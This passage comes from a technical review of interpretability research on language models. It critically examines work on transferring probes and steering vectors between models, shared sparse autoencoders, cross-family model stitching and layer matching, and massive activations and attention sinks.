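Some of the gap between probes and steering comes from measuring probes by AUC. AUC can't exceed 1, so a probe near that limit can become much worse at separating the classes while its AUC falls only slightly. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the probes kept 65 to 79% of it, and steering kept less than the probes in only nine of the twelve cases. The twelve cases also aren't independent, because they share the same three models. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, steering kept less than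 the probes in all six pairs on both scales.

The maps may also favour probes over steering vectors. Their $R^2$ was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A probe works if the map gets one number right, whereas the later layers respond to every component of a steering vector, including the map's errors. Steering with a map fitted on texts closer to the concept would show how much of the loss comes from the models rather than the map.

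They also transferred each kind of direction by the wrong rule. The table gives the range of what the directions kept.

| Direction | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probes into Gemma | 86 to 91% | −10 to 17% |
| Probes into Llama or Qwen | 81 to 91% | 62 to 87% |
| Steering vectors from Gemma | 62 to 81% | −13 to 7% |
| Steering vectors from Llama or Qwen | 44 to 93% | 21 to 85% |

The choice of rule matters a lot when Gemma is involved. The reason must be that the map stretches some directions far more than others, as in the example with $10a$. The overall size of Gemma's hidden states can't explain it, because neither AUC nor the steering comparison depends on a direction's length. A Procrustes map, which can't stretch anything, carried probes about as well as the ridge maps in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept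 57% and 76%.

### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, instead of translating an SAE after training. The models have different tokenizers, so the team cut each text into stretches that end at the same place in all four and used the hidden state at the end of each stretch.

Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces activations $a_m$ for a common list of 32,768 features, and its own decoder. The models choose together which 128 features to use:

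$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing by the length prevents the model with the largest activations from determining the features alone. In half of the training steps, the features are selected using only one randomly chosen model, so that the SAE also works when only one model is running. The loss trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's state, both from that model's activations and from every other model's. Reconstructing from the other models' activations ties each feature to the same content in all four models.

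When each model used the shared SAE alone, it explained 80.3% of the variance on average, slightly less than the 83.1% for separate SAEs. Passing one model's activations through another model's decoder explained 74.9%. Ognev and colleagues report that this beats the best affine stitch between the raw streams for all twelve ordered pairs.

The comparison isn't quite even, because these cross-model figures rely on information from the target, while an affine stitch uses only the source. The choice of features depends partly on the target, and each token's activations are rescaled to a length computed from the target's state. In an earlier, smaller run, replacing this per-token rescaling with one fixed scale per model lowered the explained variance from 60.2% to 54.5%.

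Adding a new model to a finished dictionary gives a fairer comparison. Ognev and colleagues trained the shared SAE on three models, froze it, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Gemma. On its own, Gemma reached 98% of the explained variance of its separate SAE, compared with only 69% when connected through a linear map into one of the other models' streams. But the new encoder and decoder have about 75 million weights, and a matrix between the two streams has 2.4 million. The result is encouraging for reusing a labelled dictionary, but success with a more powerful map is weaker evidence that the models already had a common format.

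Another experiment suggests that much of the agreement comes from training. Without the reward for reconstructing other models, each model's own reconstruction hardly changed, but the variance explained across models fell from 60.2% to 4.2%. So four models can share a list of features and reconstruct their own states well even when their activations are nearly useless to one another's decoders.

The shared features are more consistent across models in what they detect than in how they affect the output. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe the features, then scored how well each description fitted in each model. Scores for how clearly a description identified its feature correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for whether the feature influenced the output as described correlated at only 0.37. The gap was much smaller for separate measures of what activates a feature and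 what it does to the output, which correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. Steering with the same feature pushed all four models towards the same concept, but features that detect a single token never steered any of them.

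## Stitching models from different families

A stitch between model families, such as from Llama to Qwen, can't rely on a shared tokenizer or similar training text. Different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens, so it is unclear which hidden states to match. The models may also differ in depth and design, so a layer in one has no predetermined counterpart in the other.

### Matching tokens

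Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, match tokens by character offset. For each token, they count the characters from the start of the text to the token's end. If $e^T_i$ is this count for token $i$ of the target and $e^S_k$ the count for token $k$ of the source, the match for token $i$ is the first source token that ends at the same place or later:

$$j(i) = \min\,\{\,k : e^S_k \ge e^T_i\,\}$$

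Suppose the target cuts "unhappy dog" into three tokens and the source cuts it into two:

| Target token | Ends at character | Matched source token | Ends at character |
|---|---|---|---|
| "un" | 2 | "unhappy" | 7 |
| "happy" | 7 | "unhappy" | 7 |
| " dog" | 11 | " dog" | 11 |

The rule pairs one source state with two different target states. No map can produce both, so a regression produces something near their average. The content of the first pair also doesn't match, because the source model has already processed "happy" while the target model still has to predict it.

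Generation is also difficult because each token the target's output head picks has to go back into the source as text, and the source may split that text into different tokens.

Other studies avoid the mismatch. *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, keeps only passages that both tokenizers split identically. Longer passages are less likely to qualify, so Tedeschini limited them to 32 tokens and still lost about a third of the text. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token of each prompt. Both models have processed the whole prompt by then, so no tokens need to be matched, but each prompt yields only one pair of states per layer.

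### One model's states and another's output head

Gorbett and Jana also avoid the layer problem by stitching at the end. They run the whole source model, map its final hidden state into the target's residual stream, and use the target's output head to predict the next token, without running any of the target's layers. They fitted each map by ridge regression on 4,000 examples and changed no weights in either model.

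To test free writing, they gave the stitched models 100 instructions, and two other language models rated the answers from 1 to 10. They measured how similar two tokenizers are by the exact match rate, the share of tokens that agree position by position when both cut the same text. These are some of the results:

| Source | Output head from | Exact match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 4.68 |
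| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 4.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.93 | 4.31 |
| Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral Nemo | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.23 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 1.18 |

Without stitching, Llama 3 8B scored 7.05, Qwen2.5-14B scored 6.65 and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.00. The best stitched models therefore write coherent text, but only about as well as the intact Qwen2.5-0.5B. One answer about dogs' sense of smell ends by repeating "highly specialized" over and over.

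Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the score correlated with the exact match rate at $r = 0.898$ and with the overlap between the two vocabularies at $r = 0.822$. The high correlation mostly reflects a gap between pairs that work and pairs that fail, rather than a smooth relationship. The appendix lists scores for 18 of the larger pairs, of which 11 work and 7 fail. The correlation is 0.91 across all 18, but only 0.38 among the 11 that work.

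In six of the seven failures, the output head comes from Gemma 3 or Mistral-7B, whose tokenizers differ greatly from those of the sources. Something else about these two models could also be responsible. The seventh, the stitch from Qwen2.5-14B to Mistral Nemo, scored 1.86, while the reverse stitch scored 4.13. The exact match rate is the same both ways, so it can't explain the difference.

The source model's size seems to matter too. Sources with 4 billion parameters or more often worked, and sources with 1 billion or fewer always failed, even when the tokenizers were identical. Gorbett and Jana put the threshold at 4 billion, but their appendix lists no source between 1 and 4 billion. They attribute the failures to the limited capacity of small models, but that can't be the whole reason, because Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 4.00 with its own output head and 1.18 with Llama's. A small model also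 has a narrower residual stream, which limits the rank of the map, and the larger model's output head may need more dimensions to distinguish between its tokens.

### Why a stitched model can beat its target

Gorbett and Jana also tested five pairs of models in both directions on 100 MMLU questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Source | Output head from | Source alone | Target alone | Stitched |
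|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 270M | 58 | 22 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3 8B | 22 | 58 | 20 |
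| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 70 | 21 |

In the first five rows, the stitched model scores higher than the model that supplied the output head. With Qwen as the source, the stitched model answers 68% of questions correctly even with the output head of Gemma 3 270M, a model that scores below chance on its own. This is possible because the source does nearly all the computation, including computing the answer, and the target contributes only one matrix.

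The regression trains the map to reproduce the target's states on every token of the training questions. The two models probably make similar predictions on most of these tokens, so the map mainly learns how the target's final state encodes a given prediction, rather than learning to copy the target's mistakes. If Qwen's state encodes the answer "B", the map produces a state that Gemma's output head decodes as "B", even on a question where Gemma would have answered "D".

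Gorbett and Jana emphasize that transfer works much better from strong models to weak ones. Part of this difference arises because they compare the stitched model's score with the target's. Compared with the source's own score, the stitched model loses an average of 3 points going from strong to weak and 7 points going from weak to strong, which is a much smaller asymmetry. The 7-point average would probably be larger if Gemma 3 270M weren't already scoring at the level of guessing, which leaves its score little room to fall.

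With 100 questions, these differences are also uncertain. For a true accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is about 5 percentage points for $p = 0.58$. A measured score of 58% is therefore compatible with anything from about 48 to 68%. The contrast between 22 and 68% is far too large to be chance, but a difference of two points means nothing. (Every model answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question would be more precise than comparing totals.) In a later experiment in the same paper, the stitch from Llama 3 8B to Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% instead of 48%.

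### What the depth sweep tests

That later experiment asks at what depth two models become compatible. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths, using about 1.55 million pairs of tokens, and again measured the percentage of correct MMLU answers:

| Where the hidden states come from | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three quarters of the way | 0 | 0 |
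| Before the last layer | 67 | 0 |
| After the last layer | 70 | 58 |
| After the final normalization | 70 | 58 |

They conclude that linear compatibility between models is a "late-stage, output-space phenomenon" and doesn't indicate shared reasoning.

The sweep can't support this conclusion about the middle layers. As the paper describes the procedure, the mapped states from every depth went straight to the target's output head, skipping the target's remaining layers. A map from layer 14 of Qwen to layer 16 of Llama approximates Llama's state halfway through the model. Even a perfect map would give the output head a state that 16 more layers should have processed first. This amounts to applying the logit lens to a stitched state, and the logit lens often fails at middle layers even within a single model.

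The score of 0% supports the same conclusion. Guessing would give 25%, so the stitched models must have failed to produce answer letters, and they produced fragments of rare words instead. A simple control would be to send Llama's own state from layer 16 to Llama's output head. If that also scores 0%, we can't learn anything about the map from the sweep.

The result just before the last layer fits this explanation. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the stitch from Llama to Qwen fails there because it maps into a narrower stream, but the stitch one layer later maps between the same two widths and scores 58%. Perhaps Qwen's output head can't decode states that haven't passed through Qwen's last layer, while Llama's last layer matters less for these answers.

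The paper also states that the maps fit the training pairs to machine precision at every depth, with a residual of about $10^{-12}$. If this were true, the middle states of the two models would be exact linear functions of each other, because each target coordinate gives 1.55 million equations and the map has only about 4,000 weights to satisfy them. Elsewhere, the paper reports a training loss of around 1.5 for a map from OLMo 3 7B to Llama 3 8B.

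The tiny residual probably describes how accurately the computer solved the ridge regression equations. The computer can solve them almost perfectly even when the mapped states are far from the target's. For example, without the ridge penalty, the least-squares line through the origin for the points $(1,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$ has a slope $p$ given by $14p = 13$. The slope $p = 13/14$ satisfies this equation exactly, but the line misses all three points.

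The experiments do support the claim that the final states of different models express predictions in linearly related ways. Theoretical work on linear identifiability gives reason to expect this at the last layer when models make the same predictions. The linear relationship between predictions would also explain why the tokenizer matters so much at that layer, since a prediction is a score for each token in a particular vocabulary.

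It is less clear whether the same map works on any kind of text. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between commercial and open embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using only Wikipedia articles and film reviews. They then applied classifiers trained on the target model's vectors to the mapped ones. On AG News, where the task is to classify news by topic, accuracy fell from 92–93% on the target's own vectors to 71–86% on the mapped ones. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it fell from 95–97% to 58–66%. Gorbett and Jana call the relationship "largely task-independent", but these results suggest that a map captures only what its training text contains, as did the earlier results with steering vectors for Czech and Hungarian.

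There is also evidence that models from different families are compatible at middle depth. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between families, slightly before the middle of each model, and the probes kept most of their above-chance AUC. A probe needs only one direction to be preserved, so a stronger test is to replace the whole state and run the target's remaining layers.

### Running the target's remaining layers

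Tedeschini did this with three pairs of models, cutting each model roughly 70 to 80% of the way through. In the stitch, the source SAE's encoder turns the hidden state into features, a trained affine map converts them into the target's features, and the target SAE's decoder turns those into a hidden state. A second version, called "one-block", trains the encoder, map and decoder together. Tedeschini trained both versions on next-token loss, with the language models frozen. The table gives losses in nats on passages that both tokenizers split identically.

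| Source and target | Target alone | Stitched | One-block | Perplexity ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → Qwen2.5-3B | 2.23 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 2.8 and 2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B → Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.27 | 3.14 | 2.3 and 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 2.3 and 2.2 |

A loss of 3.2 is far better than guessing, so later layers of one family can use translated states from another. This is direct evidence that compatibility exists before the output, although three quarters of the way through a model is still fairly late.

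Tedeschini compares the damage to what Chen and colleagues found when they stitched small models to larger ones of the same family. But in Tedeschini's experiments the source is always the larger model. In that direction, Chen and colleagues' stitching multiplied perplexity by only 1.2 to 1.8, so changing families probably adds some damage. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and training methods.

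The stitch is also more powerful than an affine map between streams. It is nonlinear because an SAE's encoder sets negative values to zero. Each SAE has eight times as many features as its model's stream has coordinates, so the matrix between the two sets of features has 64 times as many entries as a direct map between the streams.

On ordinary text, where the tokenizers sometimes disagree, the losses of the same stitched models rose to between 10 and 11 nats, close to uniform guessing. This probably reflects the scoring more than the hidden states. At each position $n$, the stitched model predicts from the source's tokens but is scored against the target's. After the first word the tokenizers split differently, even a perfect prediction would count as wrong. Matching tokens by character offset would remove this problem.

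In the thesis, a configuration error made some stitched models use the source's tokenizer for their output as well. The target's output head then had to score tokens by the source's numbering, in which a given number usually stands for a different piece of text. Training on next-token loss partly taught the stitches to do this, and the resulting models scored 35 to 48% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. These stitches did more than translate, since they pushed the target into using a foreign vocabulary. In plots of the target's hidden states, stitched states also form a separate cluster from the target's usual states for the same tokens. Balogh and Jelasity identified this risk in task loss matching.

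Benchmark scores varied more than the losses. The one-block stitch from Llama to Qwen scored 66.0% on HellaSwag, compared with 70.8% for Qwen2.5-3B alone and 78.3% for Llama. On MMLU, the stitches from Llama to Qwen and to Gemma could score clearly above chance, but the stitch from Qwen to Gemma never did, although its loss was about the same. Tedeschini suspects that Llama's representations are easier for other models to use. MMLU prompts also include five worked examples, so they are much longer than the 32-token passages used to train the stitches, and the two tokenizers may not split them the same way.

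### Injecting a single state

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested a smaller intervention halfway through each model. Cárdenas Piepereit directed the study, while AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the text. The map was a small neural network with a nonlinear step, so even a success would provide little evidence about whether an affine map is enough.

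He first tested retrieval. For each of 20 held-out questions, he used the map to convert the source model's state, then checked whether the closest of the target model's 20 states was the one for the same question. Chance is 5%. Accuracy was 45% from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 50% from Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B and 45% from Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B. With so few questions, a score of 45% has a confidence interval of 25 to 65%. A map from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, whose different architecture lets tokens also use information from later tokens, did no better than chance.

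He then gave the target only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the hidden state of its last token with a mapped state, and ran the remaining layers to generate 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the average hidden state of the generated text was closest to the target's state for the source's question. The controls used the mapped state of a different question.

| Source and target | Right question injected | Wrong question injected |
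|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result is 7 successes in 30 trials, with a $p$-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. With 6 successes, it would have been 0.09. The true uncertainty is also larger, because the trials are 10 questions run three times each and so aren't independent. The general subject of the question seems to have carried over. For example, a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals.

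The failures with Mistral-7B don't establish Cárdenas Piepereit's conclusion that transfer depends on the architecture, because the method might not work on Mistral at all. Injecting Mistral's own state for each question would test whether it does. The map also seems to have been trained on states averaged over all the tokens of a question, while the injection replaced the state of a single token, so the target model may have received an unusual input even when the translation was accurate.

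### Matching layers

Both studies used a cut fixed in advance, so neither can show whether other pairs of layers would have worked better. Tedeschini fixed the cut because storing the states of many layers took too much disk space.

The simplest way to match layers is by relative depth. If the source has $L_S$ layers and the target has $L_T$, then target layer $l$ corresponds to source layer $\lfloor l\,L_S/L_T \rfloor$. Another rule counts layers from the end and requires a source at least as deep as the target. The two rules can give very different matches. With Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) as the source and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) as the target, relative depth matches Llama's layer 4 with Qwen's layer 9, while counting from the end matches it with layer 24. One can also measure the similarity of every pair of layers, for example by CKA, and give the most similar source layers the most weight.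 Optimal transport looks for the assignment between the features of two layers with the smallest total mismatch, then uses these mismatches to match the layers themselves.

Sudakov and colleagues propose to learn the correspondence. Their method, MATCHA, builds each target layer's state from a weighted average of all the source's layers:

$$\alpha_{lj} = \frac{\exp(q_l^\top K h_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_l^\top K h_{j'}/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad z_l = W \sum_j \alpha_{lj}\,h_j, \qquad \hat{h}_l = z_l + F(z_l)$$

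Here $h_j$ is the source's state at layer $j$. The matrix $K$ turns it into a key of length $m$, and the learned vector $q_l$ determines how much weight each key gets for target layer $l$. The weights $\alpha_{lj}$ add up to one. For example, target layer 10 might draw 20% of its state from source layer 8, 50% from layer 9 and 30% from layer 10, and these percentages can vary by prompt. The matrix $W$ then maps this weighted average into the target's stream, and $F$ is a small nonlinear network. All layers share $W$ and $F$.

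They trained MATCHA on about a thousand prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On 300 new prompts, they measured how often the mapped state's nearest neighbour among the target's states came from the same prompt:

| Method | Equal depth | To a shallower model | To a deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
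| Relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Counting from the end | 0.72 | 0.76 | – |
| CKA | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Relative depth, linear regression | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Optimal transport | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second, third and fourth rows use MATCHA's $W$ and $F$ with a fixed layer map, so the learned layer map accounts for a gain of about 0.09 to 0.12, which is probably more than noise. For models of equal depth, relative depth and counting from the end give identical matches, and their scores differ by only 0.01. The gains were largest between models from different families.

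There were fewer training prompts than coordinates in the streams, so a linear regression could fit the training states exactly and still do badly on new prompts. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that the relationship between models is nonlinear.

For each target layer, the learned weights fall mostly on a band of neighbouring source layers at a similar relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues infer that the correspondence is many-to-many, and they support this by showing that scores dropped considerably when they kept only the strongest source layer for each target layer. However, they removed the other layers after training, when $W$ and $F$ had already adapted to averages, so some damage was inevitable. Matching layers one-to-one by relative depth from the start of training works reasonably well. Averaging several layers might also help simply because it smooths out each layer's peculiarities.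 Versions of MATCHA that used the same weights for every prompt did worse, which suggests that part of the gain comes from adapting to the input.

MATCHA also transferred probes and steering interventions between models better than the other methods. For probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA and 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth, a much smaller difference than in retrieval. Optimal transport almost never retrieved the right prompt, yet probes transferred with it reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.65. Retrieval across 300 prompts and transferring a single direction evidently depend on different parts of the state.

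These tests compare mapped states with the target's own states or use them for a specific intervention. None measures next-token loss when the target's remaining layers run on fully mapped states, so it is unclear how much a better choice of layers would improve a stitch. One could answer this for at least a few models by using MATCHA's weights to choose the cuts for Tedeschini's three pairs and comparing the losses with those at the original cuts.

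## Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Any stitch between two residual streams has to deal with a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. Two different phenomena produce such values, and the literature often uses the same words for both. A massive activation is a single number, the value of one coordinate at one token, that is thousands of times larger than typical values. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large at most tokens. These invented hidden states show the difference:

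| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summer" | 0.2 | 2,500 | 9 | −0.3 |
| " is" | −0.4 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.1 |
| " warm" | 0.1 | −0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |

Coordinate 2 has a massive activation at the first token and ordinary values at all other tokens. Coordinate 3 is an outlier dimension, although its values are much smaller than that activation.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of massive activations. The paper defines a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For outlier dimensions it uses the definition from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), which requires values above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. Llama2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and Llama2-13B has 25, and none of them contains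 a massive activation. This is partly a result of the definition. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, so a dimension that is large at only one or two tokens can't qualify.

### Early work on outlier dimensions

Researchers studied outlier dimensions before anyone had distinguished them from massive activations. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing a few coordinates disrupted BERT. They also found unusually large LayerNorm weights in GPT-2, and setting these to zero severely damaged the model. In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel reported in *All Bark and No Bite* that some coordinates in GPT-2's second-to-last layer reach values of up to 3,000, and that a few such coordinates dominate common measures of similarity. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) linked outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training text.

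Later papers disagree about who made the discovery first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel, while *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) credits *BERT Busters*. The values of 3,000 in GPT-2 may well have been massive activations, since GPT-2 has such activations at the first token.

Outlier dimensions have other proposed causes besides token frequency. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed extreme values on particular axes to the Adam optimizer. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) found that many outlier dimensions first appear in normalization, because the gain enlarges some coordinates. A coordinate can therefore be an outlier in the normalized copy that a layer reads but not in the stream itself.

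Much of this research is motivated by the fact that large values interfere with quantization, which saves memory by storing each number in only a few bits. For example, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values. If these have to cover the range from −2,500 to 2,500, they are about 20 apart, and nearly all ordinary values round to zero.

### Massive activations in Llama2-7B

Llama2-7B has massive activations in two of its 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token of the text and at the first period or newline, so a text contains at most four of them. In one example, the four values had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The ratio of the first value to the second (1.69) is almost the same as the ratio of the third to the fourth (1.68).

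The values of massive activations depend very little on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest in magnitude averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. For an ordinary coordinate, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average about 40%.

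| Massive activations | Llama2-7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Llama2-13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. The models therefore depend on these few values, even though they carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the values work like bias terms, which are constants that a model adds regardless of input.

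### How they arise and disappear

Massive activations appear suddenly. In Llama2-7B, they come from the MLP of the second layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how a single MLP can write such large values. With $h$ as the normalized hidden state, an MLP of the type used in Llama and Qwen computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot (W_{\text{up}} h)\big)$$

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged. At the tokens in question it does almost nothing, so the MLP multiplies two linear functions of $h$, and its output grows with the square of its input. For the coordinates with massive activations, one direction $s$ of unit length dominates this square:

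$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k (s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant for these coordinates. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$. A token whose $h$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $s$ would get an output about 3,300 times as large. The coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become massive at the same tokens, and the constants $\lambda_k$ set the ratios between their values.

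The first token aligns with $s$ because of its position. It can only attend to itself, so each attention part applies the same linear map to the token's normalized state in every text, and this map turns the state towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each vocabulary item as the first token, over 98% produced massive activations in all seven models they tested. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Periods and newlines can behave like a first token because they attend mostly to themselves in many attention heads of the early layers.

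The values then persist because the stream carries everything forward. The middle layers add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to these coordinates. Near the end, one or more layers write values of the opposite sign. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Raman and colleagues measured early values of −300.5 and −274.75, and the last layer wrote 299.75 and 273.5 into the same coordinates. In Llama2-13B, the last two layers add 415 and 824 to cancel −1,211.

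Massive activations could explain why Qwen3-8B depended so heavily on layer 6 in the experiments on skipping, repeating and deleting layers. In this model, they come from the MLP of the seventh layer, which is layer 6 counting from zero, as Garcia does. Deleting the layer and then inserting the usual massive values by hand would show how much of the damage comes from losing those values.

### Attention sinks

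For each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one by comparing the current token's query vector with each token's key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights still add up to one when no token is relevant, and in many heads most of the weight then goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

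Massive activations help create attention sinks through normalization. Suppose a hidden state in Llama2-7B has 2,557 and −1,507 in its two massive coordinates and 0.2 in all the others. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is about 46.4, so before the learned gain is applied, the two coordinates become 55.1 and −32.5 and the others become 0.004. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input for any two tokens with these massive activations, even if they are different words.

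Their key vectors are also nearly constant, so a head can easily learn queries that give them a high score. If a sink has a score of 1 and 100 other tokens each have a score of −6, the sink gets 92% of the attention weight. In Llama2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from the third layer on, immediately after these activations appear. The sinks' value vectors hardly change either, so attending to them adds nearly the same vector to every later token.

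Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training small GPT-2 models with an extra key and value vector in every head. These vectors are learned constants that the head can attend to instead of tokens. The models performed as well as the standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Adding only a constant value vector, or fixing the extra key and value at zero, did not remove the massive activations.

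### Which coordinates and tokens recur

The table shows where massive activations occur in several models. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, it gives the positions of the two largest.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline |
| Llama2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 788, 1384 | First token |
| GPT-2 (apparently XL) | 506, 1591 | First token |
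| Qwen2.5-7B | 458, 2570 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations occur at the first token in every model, at delimiters in several, and at function words in only a few, including Mixtral and Mistral-7B. Llama2-70B also has them at some numerals, but only in certain contexts such as dates. In all the models, massive activations affect very few coordinates, but the coordinates differ even between two sizes of Llama 2, as one would expect of separately trained models.

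Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B are the exception, since both have massive activations at coordinate 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues suspect that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral. Fine-tuning also preserves the positions and values of massive activations in most chat models, although the chat version of Mixtral loses them at newlines.

### Can a model do without them?

A finished model may depend on massive activations even if one could train an equally good model without them. The collapse after setting them to zero suggests that finished models do depend on them, but Raman and colleagues report two complications. In GPT-2, setting them to zero at the MLP's output raised perplexity only from 14.80 to 14.91. In the other models, the effect depended on where they intervened. In Llama2-13B, for example, setting the large values to zero at the MLP's output drove perplexity above one million. Setting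 the large values inside the MLP to zero, before multiplication by $W_{\text{down}}$, raised it only from 4.36 to 4.37, although they report that this also removes the massive activations from the stream.

If this is correct, the model can do without massive activations, and the collapse must have another cause. Setting only the massive coordinates to zero leaves everything else that the MLP wrote, which normalization then enlarges into an input unlike any the next layer received in training. An intervention inside the MLP removes the whole contribution. However, when Raman and colleagues replaced the values inside the MLP with their average, Llama2-13B's perplexity on two datasets stayed the same to three decimals. This is surprising if the change removes the largest numbers in the stream, as it supposedly does, so the result needs an independent check.

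The evidence that one can train models without massive activations is stronger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models similar to Llama on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that use the first token as a sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
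| Extra normalization of what each part writes | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, controlled by the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only from token 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

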